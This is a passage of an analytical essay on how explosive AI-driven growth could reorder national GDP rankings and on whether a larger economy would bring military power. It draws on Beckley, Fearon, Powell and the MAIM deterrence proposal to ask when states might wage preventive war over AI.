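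Today's robots would be a small part of an industrial explosion. The federation expects factories worldwide to install 806,000 robots in 2029, whereas Binder imagines tens of millions within a few years of AGI. The ability to make motors, batteries, sensors and steel in enormous quantities would matter more than the number of robots a country has now, and China's share of world manufacturing is a better guide to that ability.

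China also invests more, putting about 40 per cent of its GDP, or $8.6 trillion a year, into new capital, compared with about 22 per cent, or $7.2 trillion, in the United States. In the simple formula for a fully automated economy, with $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output and 5 per cent of capital wearing out each year, those rates would give growth of 8.3 per cent in China and 2.3 per cent in the United States.

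The real difference would probably be smaller. China has put much of its money into housing and infrastructure that earn little, and high returns would lead Americans to save more and foreigners to lend to them. But if neither country changed its saving habits, full automation alone would favour China.

### The countries that make the machines

Europe has a large industrial base and little computing power. The EU installed more robots than the United States in 2025, and Germany accounted for just under 25,000 of them, or 41 per cent of the EU total. But Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that EU installations fell by 11 per cent that year. The Council of Economic Advisers puts private AI investment between 2013 and 2024 at about $50 billion in the EU and more than $470 billion in the United States.

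A European boom would therefore depend on renting American AI or running Chinese open-weight models. Either might work well for European manufacturers, but growth would start later if the supplier charged high fees or its government restricted access.

Japan is in a similar position, with excellent robot makers but few AI chips. Its robot installations fell by 19 per cent in 2025, and the United States overtook it to become the second-largest robot market. Like South Korea and Germany, Japan has a strong reason to automate because its population is ageing, and machines would replace workers it is already losing.

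Taiwan and South Korea have gained most from the current boom, and their chips would be valuable in either kind of growth. Allianz Trade, a credit insurer, estimates that China accounts for 18 per cent of world trade in AI-related goods, Taiwan for 12, South Korea for 6 and Japan for 3, according to The Asset's *AI rewires trade*. These shares overstate the role of countries that import most of the parts and only assemble them.

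South Korea is the 12th-largest economy at market rates. If it grew 5 points a year faster than Brazil and Canada, it would enter the top ten in three to four years. Taiwan, which ranks 22nd at market rates, is too small to rise as far. Even if its economy doubled while all others did not grow, it would only reach 16th. At PPP, Taiwan is already in the top 20, with output of 2.41 trillion international dollars, according to 三立新聞網's *2026全球經濟體排行！台灣衝上第20名 印尼、印度成超狂黑馬* (2026).

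GDP reflects activity on a country's territory, so the nationality of AI companies can be a misleading guide to the ranking. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record where firms are headquartered and where production happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory.

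### When a large population stops being an advantage

India is the country most likely to climb the ranking without AI. At market exchange rates, the IMF expects its GDP to reach $4.52 trillion in 2027, ahead of Britain at $4.49 trillion and Japan at $4.47 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026). The IMF earlier expected India to pass Japan in 2025, which did not happen. It also projects that India will pass Germany to become third by 2031, according to Springboard India's *World Economic Outlook, 2026*.

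India's population makes a much larger rise possible. Its 1.46 billion people produce about $2,800 each a year, while 345 million Americans produce about $95,000 each. India's GDP would match America's if its output per person reached a little less than a quarter of the American level. Forecasts of India's long-run rise assume that its workers will gradually become more productive, as Chinese workers did.

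The size of a country's workforce matters more for this forecast than how fast the workforce grows. India's labour force grows by perhaps 1 per cent a year, while Japan's shrinks by about half a per cent. India's economy is growing almost 6 percentage points faster than Japan's. Because labour earns two-thirds of income, the 1.5-point difference in labour force growth accounts for only about 1 point of that gap. Most of the rest comes from India catching up in technology and equipment.

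If machines could do all the work, output would depend on how many machines a country had. A billion additional workers would add little to output, and India would have to accumulate machines like any other country, starting with far less capital than the United States or China. India's robot installations have grown by 27 per cent a year since 2020, but it still installs fewer than a thirtieth as many as China. AI could also reduce India's exports of software and office services, which are worth roughly 5 per cent of its GDP, before it gained anything from robots.

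Small countries have outproduced populous ones before when they had an industry that needed few workers. The United Arab Emirates has about 11 million people and a GDP of $661 billion, while Pakistan has more than 20 times as many people and a GDP of $450 billion. Most of the UAE's lead comes from oil and the businesses that grew up around it, and robots could have a similar effect in countries without oil. Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so countries that allowed one would attract business from those that did not.

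The Gulf states have cheap energy, empty land and sovereign wealth funds that hold more than $4 trillion. If their governments brought $4 trillion home and every $3 of capital produced $1 a year, their combined GDP would rise from $2.5 trillion to about $3.9 trillion, still slightly less than India's. India invests about a third of its GDP, or $1.3 trillion, each year, so the Gulf's accumulated savings equal about three years of Indian investment. A large poor country can therefore build more in total than a small rich one, even though it has much less capital per person.

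A small state could pass India quickly only if it had a boom that India did not share. If output in the Emirates doubled every year and India grew by 6.5 per cent a year, the Emirates would pass India in just under three years. If the Emirates grew by 18 per cent a year instead, it would take almost 18 years. A long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz might also disrupt Gulf investment in AI, as Epoch AI warned in April 2026.

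A large workforce would keep much of its value during the transition. Binder expects factories to hire more people in the first years, when robots are scarce. If people still had to do some essential tasks, populous countries could also supply more of that work. India would lose its advantage only once machines no longer needed human help, and the IMF's forecast for 2031 could come true before then.

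### Four illustrations

The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts. They show how the ranking would change under different assumptions over the ten years from 2026, using market exchange rates and holding relative prices constant.

Without AI, each economy is assumed to keep growing at a constant rate. The rates for the United States (2.3 per cent), the EU (1.1, the euro area's rate) and Japan (0.7) are the 2026 figures in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The others are 4.5 per cent for China, 6.5 for India, close to its recent pace, and 3 for everyone else. The four scenarios are:

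1. AI adds half a percentage point a year everywhere.
2. AI adds 5 points a year, in the United States at once and elsewhere after three years.
3. Output doubles every year, in the United States at once and elsewhere after two years.
4. Output doubles every year, in China at once and elsewhere after two years.

Each country's future GDP is its present GDP multiplied by its growth in each year. In the second scenario, in trillions of dollars:

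United States: 32.64 × 1.073^10 = 66.0

China: 21.55 × 1.045^3 × 1.095^7 = 46.4

The same calculation for every country gives world output of 245, so the American share is 66.0/245, or 27 per cent. In the third scenario, American output is 32.64 × 2^10, or 33,426, and China's is 21.55 × 1.045^2 × 2^8, or 6,023. World output is 59,294, so the American share is 56 per cent.

| Share of world GDP | 2026 | 1. Half a point for all | 2. Five points, US first | 3. Doubling, US first | 4. Doubling, China first |
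|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% | 24.2% | 27.0% | 56.4% | 17.3% |
| China | 16.8% | 19.7% | 18.9% | 10.2% | 43.6% |
| European Union | 17.8% | 15.0% | 14.6% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| India | 3.2% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Japan | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| South Korea and Taiwan | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Gulf states | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Everyone else | 28.8% | 29.2% | 28.1% | 16.9% | 19.7% |

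If AI adds half a percentage point to every country's growth rate, the United States stays first and China second. India rises from sixth to third, and Japan falls from fourth to sixth. These changes in rank would also happen without AI.

The order is the same with the five-point boost. The American economy ends up 1.42 times the size of China's, slightly less than today's 1.51, so a three-year head start for the United States roughly offsets a decade of faster Chinese growth. If China had the head start instead, the United States would still be about 7 per cent larger after ten years, and China would pass it three or four years after that.

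The head start matters far more when output doubles every year. In the third scenario, the United States stays first at market rates, with an economy five and a half times the size of China's, and also takes first place at PPP. In the fourth, China overtakes the United States at market rates within eight months and ends up with an economy two and a half times as large.

In both cases, India passes Britain and Japan during the first two years, but then every economy doubles at the same pace, so India remains fourth, behind Germany. At purchasing power parity, India's economy would grow to almost nine-tenths the size of America's in the first scenario but only a sixth in the third.

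A small country could do much better if its rapid growth began at the same time as the leader's. If Saudi Arabia, with about 35 million people, began doubling its economy at the same time as the United States in the third scenario, it would rise from nineteenth to fourth and push India down to fifth. If South Korea did so instead, it would rise from twelfth to third.

Ten years of doubling would make world output more than 450 times as large as today, which is hard to believe, but countries' shares of output barely depend on the boom lasting that long. The shares settle at the end of the second year, so a boom that ended everywhere in year four would produce the same ranking. If instead every country stopped growing at the same ceiling, the followers would eventually regain their old positions.

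Assuming constant prices is a more serious simplification. If the leader's goods became cheaper, as Acemoglu and Ventura's estimate implies, the American share in the third scenario would be about 44 per cent instead of 56. In the fourth, China's economy would end up about 50 per cent larger than that of the United States, instead of 150 per cent larger. The order at the top would not change, but neither country would produce half of the world's output at market prices.

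## Would a larger economy mean more power?

A state has power if it can get what it wants from other states by force, threats or payment. Scholars of international relations usually treat economic size as the basis of military power, because a state with a larger economy can pay for more soldiers and weapons and replace them faster during a war.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy found that from 1500 to the 1980s, military standing tended to follow economic standing after a delay, and the side with more productive resources usually won long wars between coalitions. In 1944, for example, American factories built about 96,000 aircraft, while Germany and Japan together built about 68,000. Kennedy also warned that a state can spend so much on its forces that it weakens the economy that supports them. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the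 political scientist Robert Gilpin similarly argued that the international order changes because economies grow at different rates, which gradually moves power away from the states that set the rules.

Economic size and power are only loosely linked, however. In *Geoeconomics, Part I*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) points out that the American economy is immense compared with Iran's, yet this has not decided the conflict between them. He thinks size still matters, because the European Union could give Ukraine enough aid to hold off Russia, which Latvia alone could not have done.

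### A large economy with little to spare

In 1820 China produced about a third of the world's output and Britain about a twentieth. Twenty years later, in the First Opium War, a British expedition sent from the other side of the world defeated China and took Hong Kong. In 1860 British and French troops entered Beijing. Most of China's output was food that its farmers ate themselves, which left the government little to tax.

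The political scientist Michael Beckley builds on cases like this in *The Power of Nations* (2018). GDP does not subtract what it costs to feed, police and protect the population. Nobody has good figures for those costs over two centuries, so Beckley uses a substitute:

**power = GDP × GDP per person**

The second factor lowers the score of countries whose people consume most of what they produce. The table compares China and Britain on both measures, using Maddison's estimates.

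| Year | China's GDP (Britain = 1) | China's GDP per person (Britain = 1) | China's power on Beckley's measure (Britain = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 6.3 | 0.35 | 2.2 |
| 1850 | 3.9 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 1870 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.3 |

Beckley's measure comes closer to what happened than GDP does, but it still overstates China's power. It rates the two countries as equal in 1850, several years after Britain had won easily. Neither measure includes steamships, better guns or the rebellions that were weakening the Chinese government.

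Beckley also tested how often each measure predicted the winner of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. GDP multiplied by GDP per person predicted the winner more often than GDP alone. For example, Germany defeated Russia in the First World War, and Japan defeated China earlier; both winners were richer per person but had fewer people. No such measure can predict every war, because states differ in how much they care about winning. The United States lost to North Vietnam despite being far ahead on both measures.

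There is also no strong reason to give the two factors exactly equal weight. On the IMF's figures for 2026, Beckley's formula makes Germany about twice as powerful as India at PPP and about 30 times as powerful at market exchange rates, even though India has nuclear weapons and more than a million soldiers.

By the same formula, the United States is about nine times as powerful as China at market exchange rates and a little over twice as powerful at PPP. If a country's population stays the same, its score rises with the square of its GDP, so tripling its GDP multiplies its score by nine. China would have to triple its GDP relative to America's to match the American score at market rates. If China's economy grew 20 percentage points a year faster, it would need a head start of five to six years to do this, compared with about two years to match American GDP.

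### When machines make the weapons

Full automation would remove much of the reason for Beckley's correction. Suppose one country has a billion people and produces $10 trillion a year, of which its people consume $8 trillion. Another has 100 million people and produces $5 trillion, of which they consume $3 trillion. Each has $2 trillion to spare, although the first economy is twice as large. If machines then raised output tenfold in both countries while consumption doubled, the first would have $84 trillion to spare and the second $44 trillion, which is close to the two-to-one ratio of their GDPs. Once people consume only a small part of what a country produces, total output is a good guide to what its government could spend on weapons.

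Automation would also make military strength depend less on how many people a state can recruit. Binder argues that an automated economy could build an arsenal without defence workers and would need ever fewer soldiers to use it, so a small country with such an economy could field more firepower than a populous country without one. At present, a country that calls up soldiers loses workers. Israel mobilised some 300,000 reservists in October 2023, and its economy shrank by about 5 per cent in that quarter, partly because so many people had left their jobs. A country that fought with machines could avoid much of that loss, though it might still need people to govern any territory it captured.

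The share of output that a government spends on weapons can matter more than the size of the economy. A state that spends 20 per cent matches the spending of a rival whose economy is ten times larger but who spends 2 per cent. Voters and taxpayers usually limit this share in peacetime. Binder thinks they would lose some of that influence if the state no longer needed them as workers or soldiers, much as governments with large oil revenues can already ignore their people. An automated dictatorship might then be more heavily armed than other countries with a similar GDP.

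### From factories to arsenals

Turning wealth into weapons takes time. Odessa Journal reported that in mid-2025 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said Russia made as much ammunition in three months as the whole alliance made in a year, with an economy 25 times smaller. On those figures, Russia made about 100 times as much ammunition per dollar of GDP. Measuring GDP at purchasing power parity, which better reflects the cost of Russian workers and materials, reduces this to about 40 times.

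NATO, the richer side, did catch up, but it needed years to make use of its wealth. Rutte expected the EU's capacity to make artillery ammunition to reach two million rounds a year by the end of 2025, six times the level of two years earlier (American Legion, 2025). By that November, more than three and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he said that NATO had reversed the gap (The Washington Times, 2025). He was still asking industry to speed up in June 2026 (NATO, 2026). Rutte wanted member states to spend more, so his ratios may exaggerate the problem.

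Robots that could do any factory job might switch from making cars to making drones faster than today's specialised production lines can. But an arsenal includes weapons built in earlier years, so a sudden lead in production changes the military balance gradually. Suppose two rivals each own ten years' worth of weapons at their current rate of production. One then doubles its weapons production every year, and the other starts doing the same two years later. If no weapons wear out, their arsenals grow as follows.

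| End of year | Leader's yearly production | Follower's yearly production | Leader's arsenal | Follower's arsenal | Ratio of arsenals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 40 | 18 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | 136 | 42 | 3.2 |

The leader produces four times as many weapons by year two but has only a third more in total. The follower therefore has some time to respond, for example by spending a larger share of its output on weapons. New kinds of weapons would shorten that time if they made the old stock useless.

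Nuclear weapons weaken the link further. North Korea has an economy less than a thousandth the size of America's, but it can threaten to destroy cities, which makes invading it extremely dangerous. A state that can still retaliate after an attack does not need to match its rival's output to deter one. Nuclear weapons protect a state from conquest much better than from economic pressure, and they do not let it dictate to others.

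An enormous industrial lead might eventually threaten even this protection. A country could build missile defences and fill the oceans with sensors to find submarines. If stopping one warhead costs ten times as much as building one, a defender spending the same share of GDP as the attacker needs ten times its economy to keep pace. In the earlier illustration, where American output doubles every year and other countries follow two years later, the American economy ends up only five and a half times the size of China's. The defence would also have to work almost perfectly, since a few warheads could kill millions of people.

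### What other countries can withhold

A large economy can be vulnerable if it relies on a small supplier. *Economic Size and Economic Power* (Krugman, 2026) draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that a country would lose its gains from trade if the trade stopped. A supplier can use the threat of that loss to demand concessions.

Krugman expects importers to suffer more than exporters in most such disputes. An exporter that loses a market can find other customers or move its workers to other industries, but an importer may have no substitute for an essential good. China's control of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, gives it more influence than one would expect from the small value of the trade. A supplier must also be willing to bear its own losses, so other countries may not believe a threat that would be ruinous for it to carry out.

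An AI boom could initially make the leading country more dependent on others, because it would lose more growth for each month it went without foreign chips or machinery. Once it made most of what it needed at home, it could ignore many foreign threats, and countries that had come to rely on its AI would be vulnerable to threats from it.

Influence abroad also depends on what a country's money can buy there, for instance when countries compete to put a naval base on a Pacific island. Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*, therefore compares economies at market exchange rates. On his figures, this makes the US economy 47 per cent larger than China's. Krugman prefers purchasing power parity (PPP), partly because exchange rates fluctuate so much, and by that measure China's economy is the largest.

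Frankel replies that PPP figures are unstable too. Successive price surveys cut the estimate of China's GDP by 40 per cent, raised it by 21, cut it by 16 and raised it by 5. His argument for market rates is convincing for aid, sanctions and bases, but a government that makes its own shells pays for them mostly at domestic prices. The choice of measure also matters for the EU, whose economy is nearly as large as America's at PPP but about 30 per cent smaller at market rates.

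### When goods become a hundred times cheaper

Both conversions start from prices, which would be a poor guide to military capacity if machines made some goods almost free. Suppose a country produces 50 units of machine-made goods and 50 units of services that only people can provide, all at $1 each. Over ten years, its factory output grows 100-fold and the price of each machine-made unit falls to one cent.

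| | At the start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made goods | 50 units at $1 | 5,000 units at 1 cent |
| Services | 50 units at $1 | 50 units at $1 |
| GDP at each year's own prices | $100 | $100 |
| GDP at the starting prices | $100 | $5,050 |
| GDP at the final prices | $50.50 | $100 |

The calculated growth for the same factories and goods depends on which prices are used. The economy has not grown at each year's own prices. It has grown about 50-fold (48 per cent a year) at the starting prices, but has only doubled (7 per cent a year) at the final prices.

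Computers have already caused this problem on a smaller scale. Karl Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated American economic growth in 1998 using the prices of different years. Growth was 4.5 per cent at 1995 prices, 6.5 per cent at 1990 prices, 18.8 per cent at 1980 prices and 37.4 per cent at 1970 prices. Computing power was so expensive in 1970 that the computers of 1998, valued at 1970 prices, dominated the economy.

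American statisticians have used a method called chain-weighting since 1996. For each pair of neighbouring periods, they calculate growth once at the earlier prices and once at the later prices, multiply the two results and take the square root. They then link the periods together. In the example, this gives tenfold growth, or 26 per cent a year. Whelan explains that the result no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of year, but the method still gives less weight to goods as people spend a smaller share of their money on them. That makes sense for measuring living standards, but the 5,000 units would matter more for military power.

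A country's share of world GDP can be even more misleading. Suppose there is one other country, which produces only services, worth $100 throughout. The first country's share of world GDP at current prices stays at 50 per cent while its factories make 100 times as much. If the other country instead makes 50 units of machine-made goods and 50 of services, and its output does not change, the cheaper goods reduce its GDP to $50.50. The first country's share then rises to 66 per cent, although it makes 99 per cent of the world's machine-made goods. If the first country's factories can make drones as easily as refrigerators, its military advantage is far greater than its GDP implies.

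AI is a present-day example. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on computing for AI rose almost sixfold, from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. The amount of computing rose almost tenfold. After adjusting for better models and algorithms, they find that AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year, or more than 440-fold over the two years. The output figure relies on benchmark scores, and Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) notes that extra capability may be worth less and less to users. Even so, a rival that tracked only spending would miss most of the growth.

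New products complicate the comparison further. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5 per cent a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 per cent a year. Food becomes so plentiful that people spend nearly all their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 per cent even though food production still grows at 5 per cent. Trammell concludes that robots able to copy themselves could make people vastly more prosperous without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse.

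Trammell still considers GDP a good way to compare the prosperity of countries at one moment. It is less reliable for comparing their military potential, because two countries with equal GDPs can produce very different things. Specialising in music or food would do little to help a country build an army, but specialising in machine tools would help much more.

### What to count instead

The Composite Index of National Capability, which political scientists use to measure power, relies mostly on physical quantities. It averages a country's shares of the world's iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending, soldiers, total population and urban population. Beckley criticises it for overrating populous countries, and it ranked China above the United States in 2000, when American forces were far stronger. In an automated economy, the three components that count people would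 matter less, and measures of robots and computing power could replace them.

The table compares China with the United States on several physical measures. The steel figure is based on 2024 production of about 1 billion tonnes in China and 80 million in the United States. The other figures come from the earlier comparison of the two economies.

| Measure | China (United States = 1) | Use as a measure of power | Main weakness |
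|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 2.3 | Nearly all automated production needs it | Includes homes and offices |
| Steel production | about 13 | Ships, vehicles and factories need it | Much of it goes into buildings |
| Robots installed in a year | 9 | Shows how quickly a country is automating | Counts simple and capable robots equally |
| AI computing power | about 0.14 | Limits how many AI workers and weapons a country can run | Some Chinese systems may be hidden |

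Trammell doubts that any one number could replace GDP for every purpose. Electricity is probably the best single measure of an automated industrial base, because it is hard to produce anything in large quantities without it and a kilowatt-hour is the same in every country and every year. But more efficient machines would let a country make more weapons from the same amount of electricity.

Averaging the measures, as the Composite Index does, can hide a missing input. A country with half the world's steel and no advanced chips would get the same average as one with a quarter of each, but only the second could build large numbers of AI-guided weapons. A state trying to judge a rival's strength would therefore learn more from knowing which input the rival would run out of first, and how long it would need to make more, than from knowing either country's rank.

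## How would states reason if they expected a fast change in rank?

A government that expected the ranking to change within two or three years would have to decide, before statistics confirmed the change, whether to trade with its rival, bargain with it or try to stop it.

Political scientists have long disagreed about which distributions of power are dangerous. According to balance-of-power theory, states arm themselves or form alliances against any country that looks likely to dominate them, as much of Europe did against Napoleon. On this view, war is least likely when the strongest states are about equal. Power-transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, holds by contrast that war is least likely while one country is clearly ahead, and most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing international rules catches up.

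Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national output to measure power. They made twenty comparisons between leading powers. War broke out in five of the ten in which one country was overtaking the other, and in none of the other ten. The sample is tiny, and some of the five pairs fought in the same world wars. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) counts 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Other scholars dispute many of these cases, partly because rivalries that led to war are easier to notice than those that did not.

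One economy overtaking another is dangerous but does not make war inevitable. Germany's economy had become slightly larger than Britain's by 1913, a year before the two countries went to war. The American economy had passed Britain's about forty years earlier, and the United States and Britain stayed at peace.

Organski thought a fast rise was more dangerous than a slow one because both sides had less time to adjust. AI could make this problem much worse. An economy growing by 20 per cent a year might overtake its rival in under three years. NATO needed more than three years just to catch up with Russia in making ammunition.

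### When is a rival's gain a loss?

Long before any fighting, governments would have to decide whether to sell a rival chips, buy its machines or share research with it. Such deals could make both countries richer in absolute terms, but one might gain more than the other. Relative gains are a state's gains compared with a rival's.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states often refuse profitable deals because a partner that gained more could later use its advantage against them. He expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal as

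**U = V − k × (W − V)**

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state worries about the difference between them. Suppose a deal gives a state 3 and its partner 5. If the partner is a trusted ally and k is 0.2, the deal is worth 2.6 to the state. If the partner is an enemy and k is 2, the same deal is worth −1, so the state refuses.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, replied that this worry about a rival's larger gain comes from a state's circumstances and need not be part of its basic preferences. The states in his model care only about their own prosperity. They still turn down unequal deals if a partner could gain by using its extra wealth to attack them, but they accept the same deals if war would be too destructive to be worth starting. A rival's larger gain might therefore matter little between nuclear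 powers.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains can seriously obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more. Suppose a deal gives one country 2 and another 3. If they are the only two countries, the first loses 1 relative to the second. If there are nine others that gain nothing, the first gains 2 while the rest gain an average of 0.3. Refusing the deal would then avoid the loss relative to one country but give up the gain relative to the other nine.

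Compounding could make small differences in gains much more important. Suppose a deal lets a rival's AI boom begin earlier but doesn't change when the other country's begins. The table shows how much larger the rival's economy becomes relative to the other country's.

| Rival's boom begins earlier by | 5 points of extra growth | 20 points of extra growth | Output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
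| 1 month | 0.4% | 1.7% | 6% |
| 3 months | 1.3% | 5% | 19% |
| 1 year | 5% | 22% | 100% |

Selling a rival $100 billion of AI chips would add at most 0.3 per cent to American GDP for one year. If the sale brought the rival's boom forward by a month and both economies then doubled every year, the rival's economy would be 6 per cent larger relative to that of the United States than it would have been without the sale. A government that thought as Grieco describes would ask a far higher price for the chips, or refuse to sell them.

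By Powell's argument, a 6 per cent difference would still be harmless if neither country could use it to win a war. Compounding would matter to his argument only if it eventually made the difference large enough for an attack to be worthwhile. Compounding could weaken Snidal's argument more directly. If only two countries had AI booms, the others would soon be too small to affect the contest, and the world would resemble the two-state case in which cooperation is hardest.

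American policy already shows some concern with relative gains. The Council of Economic Advisers quotes the president's declaration that America will win the AI race. It also describes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, which makes chipmaking equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres. The partnership fits Snidal's suggestion that relative gains may shape who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate.

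### The promise a rising state cannot keep

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a peaceful division that both would prefer. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning it all, and fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. The stronger state can expect 48 from war and the weaker 32. Both would do better by dividing the territory 55 to 45, so the dispute alone doesn't explain why they would fight.

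*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main answers. The first is that states know things about their own strength that they cannot safely reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have made the plan less likely to work. A government with a secret AI system could face the same problem.

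The other answer, a commitment problem, applies even when both sides know everything. A deal fails because a state that will be stronger later cannot guarantee now that it will keep its word, since no world government can force it to.

A small example shows how this can cause a war. Two states share a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. Either can start a war, which costs each side 0.1 and gives the winner both prizes. The declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning today but only a 0.2 chance next year. If it attacks now, it can expect

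**0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5**

The rising state would like to avoid this war, so it offers its rival the whole of this year's prize. Next year, however, the declining state could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting for the remaining prize, so the rising state will offer it no more than that. The best peace is therefore worth

**1 + 0.1 = 1.1**

The declining state attacks, although both states would do better with a deal than with war. If the rising state gave up all of this year's prize and 0.6 of next year's, the declining state would get 1.6 instead of the 1.5 it can expect from war, and the rising state would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But both sides know that the rising state could break its promise next year and keep 0.9 of that year's prize.

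If the declining state's chance fell only to 0.7, it could still expect 0.6 from a war next year. Peace would then be worth 1.6, so the state would not attack. In this example, war becomes attractive when the chance of winning falls by more than 0.2 within a year. A slower decline can also make war attractive if more is at stake later. With three yearly prizes, a fall of just over 0.1 in the first year would be enough.

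Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, underlies several other kinds of war. Sometimes states bargain over something that itself affects which of them is stronger, as Czechoslovakia did in 1938. Advanced AI chips could have a similar effect, since a country that gave them up to satisfy a rival would be weaker when the rival made its next demand.

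In these models, the declining state starts the war because the rising one does better by waiting. Organski expected the rising state to start it, and some historical cases support his view. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they entered the Second World War. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after an American embargo had cut off most of its oil. A rising state might therefore fight if it thought a stronger rival was about to stop its rise. Controls on chip exports could create that fear even if the country imposing them wanted only to protect its lead.

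### Why a real government might not attack

The example leaves out much of what would make a government hesitate, above all nuclear weapons and doubt about whether the shift will happen. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of war now | Value of the best peace |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| The shift has only a one-in-four chance of happening | 1.5 | 1.55 |
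| War costs each side 1 instead of 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| War settles only this year's prize | 0.8 | 1.1 |

With any one of these changes, the declining state prefers peace. It attacks only if it thinks the shift has more than a one-in-three chance of happening. Most economists do not expect explosive growth, and even an AI boom might stall or spread quickly to other countries. A government with such doubts would have a strong reason to wait.

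The cost of war also has to be far higher than in the original example to prevent war by itself. A small increase makes no difference because it also makes fighting next year less attractive, so the rising state doesn't have to offer as much then. Each side's cost would have to exceed 0.6, more than half of a year's prize.

A nuclear war would cost far more than that. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even massive growth from AGI would give a country no meaningful advantage in invading a nuclear-armed rival. To remove the risk of retaliation, the country would have to destroy all the rival's hidden submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at once, and thousands of steps would have to go right without a rehearsal. The outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers depends less on which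 has the stronger army than on which will accept more risk of nuclear war, so a poorer country can prevail if it cares more about the issue.

Fearon does not think nuclear weapons rule out wars between major powers. They make conquest very unlikely, but states might still fight over places such as Taiwan. A disadvantage in conventional weapons could matter in such a war, although the losing side could threaten to escalate.

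Powell describes a separate reason why a state might go to war, which is that deterring a rival forever could cost more than removing the threat. Suppose two equally large economies each spend 3 per cent of output on their armed forces. If one doubles in size every year and keeps spending 3 per cent, while the other stands still, the second has to spend 6 per cent to match its rival after a year and 48 per cent after four. Soon after the fifth year, even its whole output would not be enough. A country without nuclear weapons might then have to find a protector or start its own AI boom.

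### Would states attack a rival's AI projects?

A state could try to stop the AI that would make its rival grow, rather than start a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this. The paper describes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any country that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its projects. It compares MAIM to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

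Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM requires a state to strike first, perhaps before its rival has harmed anyone.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. China would have to expect an American lead in superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 per cent). It would then have to delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60 per cent), and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The percentages are personal judgements, so the breakdown is useful mainly for showing where the theory could fail.

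One weak point is that there is no clear threshold for acting. A missile launch is a single event, but a country can add chips and improve its AI a little at a time, so its rivals may never know when to act. Economic growth is even more gradual, and it becomes harder to stop once it depends on thousands of factories and power stations rather than a few data centres. An attack would therefore be most effective before the boom began, when the attacker would also be least sure that a boom was coming.

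*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) analyses three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely. It finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. In the two-year example, too, the stronger a state is, the smaller the expected decline that would make it attack. A state with a 0.95 chance of winning would attack if it expected that chance to fall by more than 0.05. A state with an even chance would never attack, because attacking would be no better for it than accepting the whole of this year's prize.

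Preventive war between the United States and China could therefore become more likely if either country gained a large advantage and then saw the other catching up.

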